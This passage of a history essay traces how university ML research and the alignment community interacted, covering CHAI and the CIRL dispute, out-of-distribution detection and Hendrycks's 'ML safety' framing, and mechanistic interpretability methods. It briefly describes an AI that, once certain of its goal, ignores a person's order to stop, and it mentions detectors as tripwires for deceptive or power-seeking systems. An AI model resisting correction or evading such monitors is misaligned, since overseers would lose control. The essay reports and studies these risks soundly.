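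Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for the grant were mostly about building a field. It expected a well-funded center at a major university to make AI safety an accepted part of machine learning and to make it easier for researchers to move into the subject. It also considered Russell more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. The co-investigators included Abbeel, Anca Dragan, and professors at Cornell and Michigan. Open Philanthropy gave only a 50% chance that within two years the center would be spending $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation among the funder's technical advisers.

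Good Ventures' grant page *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) records a five-year renewal of $11,955,246, awarded in January 2021. Open Philanthropy also recommended $705,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that hired machine learning researchers to work with the center. A count based on affiliations would classify papers by the center's students as university research, though alignment philanthropy funded much of the research environment in which they wrote them.

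### The argument between Hadfield-Menell and Habryka

Over five days in 2025, Hadfield-Menell, by then at MIT, argued on X with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. Hadfield-Menell had written that the forum seemed designed to keep out people with different intellectual commitments. He described an economist who gave up on alignment after a bad reception there, but he wouldn't name the person. When Habryka asked for something he could check, Hadfield-Menell offered his own experience with CIRL.

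He said he had meant CIRL as a language for stating a class of alignment problems precisely, so that researchers could compare proposed solutions. He had never thought it was a solution. Yet for about ten years, people from the LessWrong community had come to his lab and approached him at conferences to persuade him that it didn't solve alignment.

Their main objection was what the community calls the problem of fully updated deference. A robot that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to accept correction, because the correction is informative, but that reason weakens as the robot learns. Suppose the office robot has become certain that *θ* = 0.9, and the person tells it to stop after 60 paperclips because the machine is too noisy. Noise isn't part of *θ*, so the robot can't represent the complaint and still calculates that another 30 paperclips are worth making. Uncertainty about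 the goal protects the person only while it lasts, and only if the true goal is among those the robot considers.

Hadfield-Menell accepted that this was a real problem. He said his follow-up work on a robot with an off switch had only identified conditions under which uncertainty would make a machine prefer human oversight. He thought a useful response would have been to agree that uncertainty isn't enough and then study how to maintain it. Instead, the work was dismissed as a dead end.

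Habryka answered that the idea had not been ignored. He counted more than 100 posts and at least 500 comments about it on LessWrong, and said he had spent over 50 hours on it and read the paper more than five times. He thought it had attracted more talented people than it deserved. He also said that critics had been responding to Russell, who was far more prominent and had promoted CIRL in talks and a popular book as the new framework for building AI. Hadfield-Menell had never posted a correction on the forum, so its readers had no way of knowing that the co-authors disagreed.

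The 2016 paper partly supports each of them. Its abstract presents CIRL as a formal definition of the alignment problem, which is how Hadfield-Menell describes it. But according to the conclusion, the best solution is to design "machines that provably converge to the right purpose as they go along." A reader who had just heard Russell speak could easily take that as a proposal for building safe AI.

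Lawrence Chan, a former doctoral student at the center who now works at METR, took a position between the two. He said that Hadfield-Menell had explained the intended reading to him in about 2017 and that many people at the center shared it but rarely wrote it down. Rohin Shah, another student there, gave the clearest statement of it on LessWrong, writing in a series of posts that CIRL was not a blueprint for an aligned system. Chan regretted not having written something himself. He guessed that it would have helped a lot if someone had spent about 25 hours using CIRL to analyse a proposal that forum readers cared about, such as iterated amplification.

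Chan agreed with Habryka that Russell had described CIRL differently and that Hadfield-Menell hadn't used the forum. He was less impressed by the number of posts, because he suspected that the typical commenter hadn't read the paper. That seems right. A hundred posts show interest in CIRL, but their writers may all have understood it differently from its first author.

Hadfield-Menell said that academics understood the idea without difficulty, but Chan remembered peer reviewers who harshly criticised one of the center's papers on the framework because they took it for a failed attempt at an algorithm. Even some of the center's own papers used CIRL more like an algorithm, and Chan put the 2018 paper by Malik and colleagues closer to that side. The misreading was probably common on LessWrong, but some academics made it too.

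After talking to Daniel Filan, also formerly of the center, Habryka eventually wrote that he had missed a use for CIRL, as a standard for judging how well a human and a machine work together. He agreed that this version of the idea had received little attention. Hadfield-Menell declined to read the message because it opened by disputing his description of academic norms.

### A real difference in norms between overlapping groups

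Much of the argument was about whether to judge an idea only by the paper that presents it. Hadfield-Menell thinks a published paper is fixed and critics should judge it by its own claims, as reviewers do when they don't know who wrote it. If a co-author exaggerates in a popular book, he thinks critics should criticise the book. Habryka judges ideas by everything their authors say about them, and he doubted that academics do otherwise. Both rules are reasonable, but a critic who follows Habryka's will often seem careless to an author who follows Hadfield-Menell's.

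Each also claimed science for his own side, much as Tyndall did. Hadfield-Menell called academia the engine of progress that produced the modern world. Habryka replied that science had done that, with academia only a small part of it, and that LessWrong belonged to the same broad effort. Hadfield-Menell conceded overstating his case but maintained that the forum undervalues the research training doctorates provide.

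Evidence from the time supports the division. Shah wrote his posts while the center was working on CIRL, and he would have had little need to correct the misreading if it had been rare. Hadfield-Menell's absence from the forum is also documented, though this doesn't establish whether he would have had a hostile reception. He gave his explanation for staying away years later, so it is open to the same doubts as any late recollection.

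The two groups had at least as much in common. They worried about the same risk, and the 2016 paper cites Bostrom on it. Hadfield-Menell said that this had reduced the attention he got from machine learning researchers, so the paper was too close to the alignment community for some academics as well as too academic for LessWrong. Its technical ideas came almost entirely from academic work, including a model of an assistant that has to guess its user's goal. That model was developed by a group including Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli, whose work on preferences was also a precursor of RLHF.

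Some people also belong to both the academic and alignment communities. Shah explained the center's ideas on LessWrong. Andrew Critch, a longtime poster there, went to work at Berkeley in 2017 partly because he was tired of correcting misreadings of CIRL. Shah and several other former students are now at Google DeepMind, and others went to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Filan went to MATS, and Adam Gleave founded the safety nonprofit FAR.

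## Out-of-distribution detection and the choice of the name "ML safety"

Hadfield-Menell said that CIRL got less attention from machine learning researchers because it shared the alignment community's worry. Dan Hendrycks, who also earned a doctorate at Berkeley, avoided this problem. His early papers address the fact that neural networks often give confident answers about things quite unlike the examples they learned from, a fault any engineer would want to fix. He made his case about existential risk elsewhere, to readers who already took the subject seriously.

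### Noticing an unfamiliar input

A model's training distribution is the source of its training examples, and an input from any other source is out of distribution. For example, a program trained to sort photographs of cats, dogs and horses might receive a photograph of a lorry. It can't answer "none of these", so it picks one of the three animals, sometimes assigning it a high probability. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of noticing such inputs, so that a person can look at them or the system can switch to a more cautious response.

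Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed a very simple detector. Most classifiers end in a step known as the softmax, which turns the network's raw score *z* for each class into a probability:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The detector uses the highest of these probabilities as its score and flags any input that scores below a threshold.

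Suppose the raw scores for a photograph of a cat are 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for horse. Raising *e* to each gives about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 158.5, so the highest probability is 148.4 / 158.5, or 94%. For a photograph of a lorry with raw scores of 2, 1.5 and 1, the highest probability is 7.4 / 14.6, or 51%. With a threshold of 80%, the detector accepts the cat and flags the lorry, and it needs no retraining or examples of lorries to do so.

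The probabilities are misleading if taken at face value. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network that recognised handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%. The detector still worked because real digits usually scored even higher. A randomly chosen, correctly classified digit scored higher than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

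The figure was 95% for telling small photographs of animals and vehicles from pictures of scenes, but much lower when the unfamiliar material resembled the training data. A program trained to label parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal* could tell that newspaper's text from tweets 80% of the time, but from blog posts only 61%.

Hendrycks and Gimpel presented the method as a baseline for others to improve on, and they did so themselves on some tasks. They added a component to the network that learned to distinguish clean examples from deliberately distorted ones, which raised the average detection score on unfamiliar speech from 80% to 97%. Within a year, Shiyu Liang, Yixuan Li and R. Srikant also improved on the baseline in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017). With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, they reduced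 the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted from 34.7% to 4.3%.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". Hendrycks co-wrote the survey, so he is partly describing his own work. The survey also partly attributes the influence of Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper to its method of building tests from public datasets, which let other researchers compare their detectors. Earlier work on detecting anomalies with deep classifiers had often relied on poor or private datasets.

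### Outlier Exposure

The 2016 baseline uses whatever probabilities the classifier happens to produce. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained the network to give better ones. They took a classifier that had already learned its task and continued its training with a second set of examples, the outliers, which belonged to none of its classes. The training minimises

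$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{in}}\left[-\log f_y(x)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{out}^{OE}}\left[H(\mathcal{U};f(x))\right]$$

The first half averages the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class *y* over the familiar examples, the same kind of loss as in RLHF's reward model. The second half averages *H* over the outliers. *H* is the average, over all the classes, of the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to each class, so it is smallest when the network divides its probability evenly. *λ* sets how much the outliers count, and the researchers used 0.5 for images and 1 for text.

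Suppose the outliers include the photograph of the lorry. *H* would be 2.40 if the network gave it the same probabilities as the cat, 1.18 with the probabilities in the example above, and 1.10, the lowest possible value, with an even three-way split. Training therefore pushes the network towards an even split for lorries, and the researchers hoped the network would then do the same for things in neither set. They tested it on different outliers from the ones they used in training.

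The table shows how many familiar inputs raised a false alarm when the threshold was strict enough to catch 95% of unfamiliar images or 90% of unfamiliar texts. Each figure is an average of ten runs.

| What the classifier learned to sort | Baseline | With Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| Small photographs, 10 classes | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 62.7% | 38.5% |
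| Larger photographs, 200 classes | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Photographs of places, 365 classes | 63.5% | 28.2% |
| Newsgroup posts | 42.4% | 4.9% |
| Questions | 43.5% | 0.8% |
| Film reviews | 74.9% | 27.3% |

The improvement carried over to outliers of a very different kind. Training the house-number classifier with ordinary photographs as outliers made it better at spotting emojis. But when the researchers used images with added noise as outliers, the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new anomalies no better than before. A classifier with ten classes improved as the number of outlier classes rose from ten to 30, but hardly at all beyond that. About 1% of a collection of 80 million images usually provided enough outliers.

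The remaining error rates are too high for some uses. With 100 classes, the detector still raised false alarms on more than a third of ordinary photographs, and a human operator would soon start ignoring it.

### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now use the softmax baseline mainly for comparison, and the problem it addresses is still open. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that detectors of this kind have a flaw that better engineering can't remove. A classifier's uncertainty reflects how hard it is to choose between the known classes, not whether the input belongs to any of them. A blurred photograph that could be a cat or a dog may get a low top probability even though the network was trained on pictures like it, while a fox may get a high probability for "dog". Li and colleagues find that neither Outlier Exposure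 nor larger models and datasets solve this. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a more optimistic view of scale, so researchers still disagree about how much it helps.

Language models need different scores because they don't sort inputs into a short list of classes. One option is perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model. *AP-OOD* (2026) compares several scores on five kinds of unfamiliar text, using a model with about 160 million weights. The paper's own method ranked familiar and unfamiliar text correctly 87% of the time on average, against 78% for perplexity, but its false positive rate at the usual strict threshold was 56%. That model is tiny by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about the best models of 2026. But *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026),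 a broad survey, describes today's very large models as bounded by their training data and liable to make confident mistakes on rare or hostile inputs.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's other task, predicting when a model is wrong, has also proved hard for generated text. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) evaluates a range of uncertainty scores that need no labelled examples, using the open models Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. On long answers, all the scores did little better than chance.

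### Hendrycks's motive and career

The 2016 and 2018 papers look like standard academic machine learning. They list university or research institute affiliations, were published at ICLR, a leading conference, and report results on public datasets.

Hendrycks described his motive in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of posts he and Thomas Woodside published in 2022 for the forums of the alignment and effective altruism communities. According to the series' biographical note, he left rural Missouri for college, where Bastian Stern, who by 2022 worked at Open Philanthropy, advised him to go into AI to reduce existential risk. He chose this over working in financial trading and donating his earnings, which effective altruists call earning to give. He then spent a week on general capabilities research to gain the freedom to choose his own topics. During that week he created GELU, a component of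 neural networks, and he moved to safety immediately afterwards.

This recollection dates from several years later and was meant for readers who would approve of it. The 2016 paper is reasonably consistent with it. Several of the paper's networks use GELU, which fits the recalled order of events, and the introduction gives the needs of "AI Safety" as a reason for the work, citing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* from the same year. It doesn't mention extinction. The paper therefore supports an early interest in safety, but the evidence that existential risk motivated the work is Hendrycks's later account.

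The funding also supports this reading, though not conclusively. In the 2018 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues thank the Future of Life Institute for a grant. The CIRL paper also acknowledges the institute, an existential-risk nonprofit. Business Insider's *These are the research projects Elon Musk is funding* reports that Musk and Open Philanthropy paid for the institute's first round of grants. The grant probably came from that round, since Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*, lists $200,000 for an anomaly detection project led by Dietterich, the 2018 paper's last author.

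Dietterich didn't share Hendrycks's reasons. When Musk gave the institute $10 million, Oregon State University published Dietterich's view that the biggest risk was algorithms that "may not always work". He considered self-aware machines that try to exterminate humans more science fiction than fact. Two of the paper's three authors thus had quite different ideas of what made AI dangerous, but the same experiments were useful for both concerns.

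Hendrycks did his doctorate in the lab of Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*. According to the biographical note, he chose to work on deep learning when most of the safety community was working on reinforcement learning. He held fellowships from Open Philanthropy and the US National Science Foundation. After the doctorate he started the Center for AI Safety, and in 2023 he also became safety adviser to Musk's company xAI. He receives a symbolic salary of one dollar for that job and has no shares, according to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a conference biography. He told TIME that he considered competitive pressure the largest risk factor and that joining xAI hadn't changed his mind (*Dan Hendrycks*, a profile from about the time of the appointment). He has since been on both sides of credit disputes over other techniques.

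Hendrycks's relation to effective altruism is less clear than his concern about existential risk. A critic on the movement's forum, citing press reports, wrote that he had completed a programme run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours and had taken $13 million in donations from Open Philanthropy and the FTX Foundation. The critic complained that he still denied being an effective altruist when journalists asked. The reports and his denial may both be true, since people can accept a movement's advice and money without considering themselves members.

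### One research agenda for two audiences

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) sets out a research agenda under a name that machine learning researchers could easily accept. Its four authors worked at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI. The paper defines ML safety as research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with an emphasis on "long-term and long-tail risks". Long-tail risks come from rare events that can do great damage.

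"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" divides the field into four areas. Robustness means withstanding unusual events and attacks, monitoring means spotting hazards, alignment means giving systems the right objectives, and systemic safety covers wider problems such as cyberattacks and poor decisions by institutions. This makes the alignment community's central subject one of four areas, alongside problems that many university researchers were already working on.

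The monitoring section begins with anomaly detection. Hendrycks and colleagues compare future AI systems with nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers, where operators need early warning and few false alarms. They also mention the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. They discuss systems that might deceive their overseers or seek power. They cite a paper by Andrew Critch and David Krueger with "Human Existential Safety" in its title, but the main text never argues that AI could end humanity.

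In the fifth post of *Pragmatic AI Safety*, Hendrycks and Woodside explain that the 2021 paper was for academics, many of whom "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". In the post, they cover much the same areas and add the argument about existential risk. They write that anomaly detection could provide tripwires for misaligned systems, catch AI systems that are deceiving people, and help hospitals notice engineered pathogens. An ideal detector would give early warning of rogue AI. They also list objections that the academic paper had no reason to raise. One is that detecting a rogue system is no help if it is already almost unstoppable.

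In the post, they also pay close attention to words and reputations. They call "faithful outputs" a very easy sell to machine learning researchers, and therefore expect honest AI to attract more people. They note that few people associate safety with research on trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model. They see this as a chance to steer an existing field towards work on existential risk while safety researchers build their careers in it.

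In an earlier post in the series, Hendrycks and Woodside write that many machine learning researchers roll their eyes at talk of alignment or safety, and that bringing up superintelligence straight away could hurt the speaker socially or backfire. Their general strategy is to use well-defined problems, metrics, prizes and funding instead. They acknowledge that the work may drift from its goal if the people doing it don't share the original concern, so researchers and funders who do share it have to keep the work relevant.

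Neither the paper nor the fifth post explains the choice of the name "ML safety". It is a fairly safe inference that the name served the same purpose as leaving out the argument about extinction, because Hendrycks and Woodside openly treat acceptance by machine learning researchers as something to plan for.

They also told alignment readers that much of the older, more theoretical work had made little progress, and that the community should adopt academic habits such as measurable results and anonymous review. Much like Tyndall, Hendrycks stressed reliability to one audience and existential risk to the other, and the research was relevant to both. Unlike Tyndall, he publicly explained what he was doing within about a year.

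Hendrycks (2023) combined the two versions in a February workshop talk, *Surveying Safety Research Directions*. He used the same four areas but spoke openly of weaponised AI, bioweapons and existential danger.

### Krueger's recollection

David Krueger, a machine learning professor who organised a 2023 public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, remembers this as a pattern across the field. He writes that safety entered mainstream AI research in a "sanitized" version without existential risk, because its supporters had to present it that way. In his account, alignment became popular from about 2020 because companies and researchers needed to get large language models to do what people asked, and most of the newcomers weren't seriously concerned about extinction. In 2021 and 2022, more colleagues began telling him they were worried, but many still hinted at the subject to see how others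 would react.

Krueger wrote this account years later, and he has a stake in it because he had been arguing for more openness about extinction. But the 2022 posts are independent evidence from the time, and they describe the same reluctance among academics and the same decision to accommodate it. If the wording of papers was partly strategic, a paper that doesn't mention extinction is only weak evidence that its authors weren't thinking about it.

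### Methods that don't depend on the motive

The detection papers are still academic work. Reviewers could check the false alarm rates without knowing what Hendrycks thought about superintelligence, and Liang, Li and Srikant could improve on the baseline without sharing his concerns. Later researchers did not need to share them either. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) uses the softmax score as the reference point for detecting unfamiliar plant diseases. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) includes it among the baselines for models of tabular data. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) is a new benchmark for out-of-distribution detection on photographs.

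Calling the 2016 baseline alignment-community work would therefore mean applying the label in hindsight, unless motive alone decides it. Hendrycks and Gimpel mention AI safety as one ordinary reason among others, and they don't position themselves against anyone. By contrast, one author of the 2021 paper wrote the next year that they had left out an argument because of how academics would react, so the division between the two audiences shaped the text.

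The strategy also made the work harder for alignment researchers to recognise. In a forum discussion about academic safety papers, one reader who had spent about two hours on papers and websites said they could summarise the work fairly quickly but struggled to see what had motivated it. Others recommended the fifth *Pragmatic AI Safety* post as a guide. Another commenter thought the community should stop judging research by its motives, because some work by people uninterested in existential risk was more relevant to it than work by people who were interested.

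## Mechanistic interpretability: two communities studying the same models

From about 2021 to 2024, university language researchers and the mechanistic interpretability community studied the internals of language models with much the same methods, but mostly apart from each other. In out-of-distribution detection, by contrast, people with very different fears about AI could work in one literature and at the same conferences. The evidence for a real division is stronger in interpretability than in RLHF, CIRL or out-of-distribution detection.

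### A name coined for image models

Chris Olah, who coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", has worked at three frontier labs: Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worked at the same three and credits Olah with one of the first systematic attempts to open up neural networks and understand all their parts. Olah had also co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so he knew the alignment community's concerns. But in an interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he gave a motive that any scientist might share. He wanted to know how neural networks do things that nobody knows how to program.

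In 2020, machine learning research focused mostly on image recognition. Saphra found that more than three times as many papers at that year's ICML cited the main computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference. Interpretability research relied mostly on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's answer. A saliency map might show that a network relied on a dog's head to recognise a dog, but not how it got from pixels to "dog". Several researchers had also begun to doubt that the maps reflected what networks do. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah has confirmed more than once that he chose the term "mechanistic interpretability" to set his work apart from saliency maps.

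In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) set out the alternative. They studied an image-recognition network neuron by neuron and described its contents as features, such as a curve or a floppy ear, and circuits, which are features joined by weights. One neuron detected cars by combining window detectors at the top of a region with wheel detectors at the bottom. In one of several tests of such explanations, they set all the weights for curve-detecting neurons by hand according to their theory, and the result behaved much like the original.

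Olah and colleagues also found that some neurons were hard to interpret because they were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to unrelated things. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The network also had a clean car detector in one layer but spread the car feature over several neurons in the next, most of which mainly detected dogs. The team called this superposition and suggested that it let a network store more features than it had neurons.

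The word "mechanistic" was not yet prominent. *Zoom In* uses it in a note on who contributed what, to describe research that Olah had begun in 2018. He was distinguishing between two ways of studying image models, and the distinction had nothing to do with universities or the alignment community. He had presented the ideas at academic institutes, and the acknowledgements thank several neuroscientists. Alignment researchers noticed the work too, and a forum post recommended it to them as soon as it came out.

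### The move to language models

Since about 2016, university researchers had been publishing focused studies of how neural networks represent language. They trained probes, looked for individual neurons that tracked grammar or sentiment, and studied attention heads, which move information from earlier words to the current one in transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. In November 2018, they held the first BlackboxNLP workshop, which immediately became one of the most popular at any ACL conference. By 2020, ACL had given the subject its own track in the main programme.

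Olah's group turned to the same networks after moving to Anthropic. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) gave the term "mechanistic interpretability" its first explicit definition, comparing the work to turning a compiled program back into readable code. They started with toy models of at most two layers. Their best-known finding was the induction head, which continues a repeated pattern. Given the sequence "A B A B A", a head in the first layer marks each item with the one before it, so each B carries the information that it follows an A. To predict what comes after the final A, an induction head in the second layer looks for an item with that mark, finds a B and raises the probability that B comes next.

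Elhage and colleagues write that they follow the lead of several earlier papers on attention heads. They say the main difference is their goal, which was to give a complete account of the computation and not only describe what each head attends to. They add that most of their mathematical observations were not new, and that another group had already derived the decomposition central to their method. They admit that they can't do justice to the wider literature, and refer readers to a review.

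According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, popular tutorials on mechanistic interpretability often begin their account of language model research in 2021 or 2022. Many newcomers probably missed the previous five years of work as a result. Saphra and Wiegreffe grant that the approach was new in computer vision, and that the work on induction heads went beyond earlier studies by explaining how pairs of heads work together. For language, though, they consider the goals and methods a direct continuation of the existing field. Both come from that older field, so they have some stake in this conclusion, but the histories of two central methods support it.

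### Activation patching

A probe can show that a network's activations contain some information, but not that the network uses it. Activation patching tests for use by moving a piece of the network's internal state from one run to another:

1. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in the city of", and saves the activations.
2. The researcher runs it on a second prompt that should give a different answer, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of".
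3. The researcher repeats the second run but replaces one activation, for example the output of a single attention head, with the saved one from the first run.
4. If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that activation carries information that affects the answer.

Researchers usually measure the movement with the model's raw scores for the two answers. Suppose the score for Rome minus the score for Paris is 4 in the first run and −4 in the second. After patching one head, the difference in the second run is 2. The share of the original gap that the patch has restored is

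$$\frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{second}}}{d_{\text{first}} - d_{\text{second}}} = \frac{2 - (-4)}{4 - (-4)} = 75\%$$

If patching another head moves the difference only to −3.6, that restores 5%, and the researcher would look elsewhere. Repeating this for every head and layer maps where the information about the landmark travels.

The result shows that one state causally affects one choice between two answers, but not how the network produced that state. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that changing a behaviour by intervening inside a network is much weaker evidence than identifying the mechanism behind that behaviour.

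Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the first use of patching on neural networks to two groups in 2020, Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues, both working on language. A 2022 paper by Kevin Meng, David Bau, Alex Andonian and Yonatan Belinkov made the method famous. They used it to locate where a language model stores facts and then edited those facts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) cites this paper and a follow-up by the same four authors and one more. Belinkov is the BlackboxNLP founder who later criticised *Representation Engineering*.

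Neel Nanda, a co-author of the 2021 Anthropic paper who now leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote a popular guide to the field in 2022. He credited activation patching to Meng and colleagues and classed the method as mechanistic, but he classed their paper as non-mechanistic. No technical definition easily explains why he classed them differently, because the paper uses the method to study a model's internals. Culture and research taste do explain it, since Nanda's guide used them in part to separate the field from other interpretability research.

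### Sparse autoencoders

Superposition makes individual neurons hard to interpret. An essay in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, the series that began with the 2021 paper, compares the problem to reading a computer's memory. If each location holds one thing, an engineer can work out what it means, but a network's activations have to be split into meaningful pieces first. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to do this. It rewrites a model's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any given input, and then rebuilds the original activations from that list. In its standard form, training minimises

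$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f(x) + b_d$$

Here *x* is the list of activations and *f* is the list of feature strengths. ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. *x̂* is the rebuilt version of the activations, and the first half of *L* is the squared error between *x̂* and *x*. The second half adds up the feature strengths, which penalizes the autoencoder for every feature it uses, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. Each column of *W_d* is one feature's direction, the pattern of neurons it stands for. Researchers keep these directions at a length of 1 because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by using very small strengths and very long directions.

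Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and the autoencoder has learned three features. Cooking activates only the first neuron, with direction (1, 0), and law activates only the second, with direction (0, 1). Music activates both, with direction (0.6, 0.8). A text about music produces the activations (3, 4). A researcher who read the neurons one at a time would conclude that the text was about cooking and law.

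The autoencoder can rebuild (3, 4) exactly by using either cooking at strength 3 and law at strength 4, or music alone at strength 5, because 5 × 0.6 = 3 and 5 × 0.8 = 4. With *λ* at 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first option and 0.5 for the second, so training favours music. It also favours a strength slightly below 5. At 4.95, the error is 0.0025 and the penalty is 0.495, for a total of 0.4975, the lowest possible.

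The example also shows a weakness, because a text about both cooking and law could produce the same activations and the autoencoder would still identify music. The objective favors the simplest description, and whether that description matches the network's own features depends on assumptions, chiefly that features combine by addition and that few are active at once. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that researchers still have to check the features with causal experiments, as they did with the older methods.

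The alignment community came to sparse autoencoders through work on polysemantic neurons. In 2020, Olah and colleagues hoped to "unfold" a network into purer features. Anthropic then studied superposition in toy models, and Lee Sharkey and others published an interim report on taking features out of superposition. In 2023, Hoagy Cunningham, Sharkey and colleagues showed that sparse autoencoders could find readable features in language models. That year Anthropic also published *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Trenton Bricken and colleagues, which quickly led to a lot of follow-up work.

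The academic route is much longer. Barez and colleagues write that sparse autoencoders build directly on decades of research on sparse coding, beginning with a 1996 paper by neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field. Saphra and Wiegreffe list a series of papers on sparse representations in language research from 2018 onwards, including work by Subramanian and colleagues on turning word vectors into sparse lists that people could interpret. Later work on large language models applied the same main idea to a harder problem, because a model's activations depend on the whole text, whereas word vectors give each word one fixed list of numbers.

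The two routes were not completely separate. Olah and colleagues thanked Olshausen, among other neuroscientists, in *Zoom In*, three years before *Towards Monosemanticity*. This doesn't show that Olshausen suggested the method, but it strongly suggests that Olah's group had some contact with the tradition behind it.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

By 2024, researchers were using the word in ways that gave different answers about the same paper. Saphra and Wiegreffe separate four meanings:

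| Meaning | What counts as mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside the network linking its input to its output |
| Broad technical | Any research on a model's internals, including its weights and activations |
| Narrow cultural | Any research from the mechanistic interpretability community |
| Broad cultural | Any research on interpreting AI, especially language models |

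A probe that detects whether a sentence is in the past tense is mechanistic in the broad technical sense. It is mechanistic in the narrow technical sense only if the researcher also shows that the network uses the information. Whether it counts in the narrow cultural sense depends on who trained the probe.

Some researchers want an even stricter technical definition that requires a complete path from input to output. This would exclude the induction head as Anthropic described it, because a complete explanation would also have to cover how the model recognises the repeated pattern and how it turns the head's output into a prediction. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, one of whom works at the UK AI Security Institute, propose another strict definition that requires explanations to be causal and falsifiable, among other things. Much of the work called mechanistic would not meet these requirements.

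The word "mechanistic" even lost its original contrast. Gradients measure how sensitive an output is to a small change in each part of the input or network. Many saliency maps are based on them, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability, including Nanda, now also use them to speed up the search for important components. Jacob Andreas, a language researcher, wrote in 2024 that the difference seemed to be "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network".

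### Separate venues and complaints of rediscovery

Andreas was only partly joking, because the networks were separate. The training programme MATS became an important way into mechanistic interpretability for people from outside machine learning, and charities linked to effective altruism gave the field millions of dollars. The first self-described mechanistic interpretability paper at an academic conference appeared only in 2023, at ICLR, when BlackboxNLP was in its sixth year.

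After academic publication brought the two groups into contact, members of the older community began complaining on social media. Andreas remarked that it was that time of the year when people reinvent probing, and others wrote that particular results were not new or had already been published. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who belong to the older community, collected these posts. They show that the community felt ignored, but not how often its complaints were correct.

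The older community also tried to bring the newcomers in. Belinkov publicly invited them to submit to ACL conferences, and BlackboxNLP held a panel with them in 2023. Nanda conceded at the panel that his community's new interest in peer-reviewed conferences had not extended to the specialised language venues. ACL's rules on posting papers before review had put some people off, though ACL has since changed them. In slides for a November 2024 talk at BlackboxNLP, Saphra and Wiegreffe reported that mechanistic interpretability researchers rarely attended, despite this outreach.

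People drew this division at the time. Nanda's guide set the field apart by its culture in 2022, the complaints date from 2023 and 2024, and the two groups chose different venues. Neither group consistently read the other's work. Their interests also differed somewhat, with the older group drawing more on linguistics and formal language theory and the newer one concentrating on circuits and how abilities emerge during training. But patching and sparse autoencoders are part of both groups' histories, so calling either method "alignment work" or "academic work" leaves out a substantial part of its origins.

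The separation probably led to some repeated work. In 2018 and 2019, language researchers found that a badly designed probe could seem to extract more information from random vectors than from a trained network's representations. They responded by insisting on baselines and simpler probes. Mechanistic interpretability researchers later had similar arguments about whether their own tools beat simple alternatives. They could have learned from the older debate, though nobody can say how much time they would have saved by knowing it better.

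The older community eventually took up the newer community's name because students wanted to work on mechanistic interpretability, funders wanted to pay for it, and the newer community accounted for much of the field's growth. Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that the term had stopped marking two separate groups. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, disagree and write that academia had not broadly adopted it. Their search of one large publication database found 23 works on mechanistic interpretability in machine learning for 2024, against 960 on interpretable machine learning. They note that such a search misses forum posts and papers that use the methods without the name. The two accounts probably differ because Saphra and Wiegreffe describe researchers who study language models, while Kowalska and Kwaśnicka looked at all of explainable AI, including medicine.

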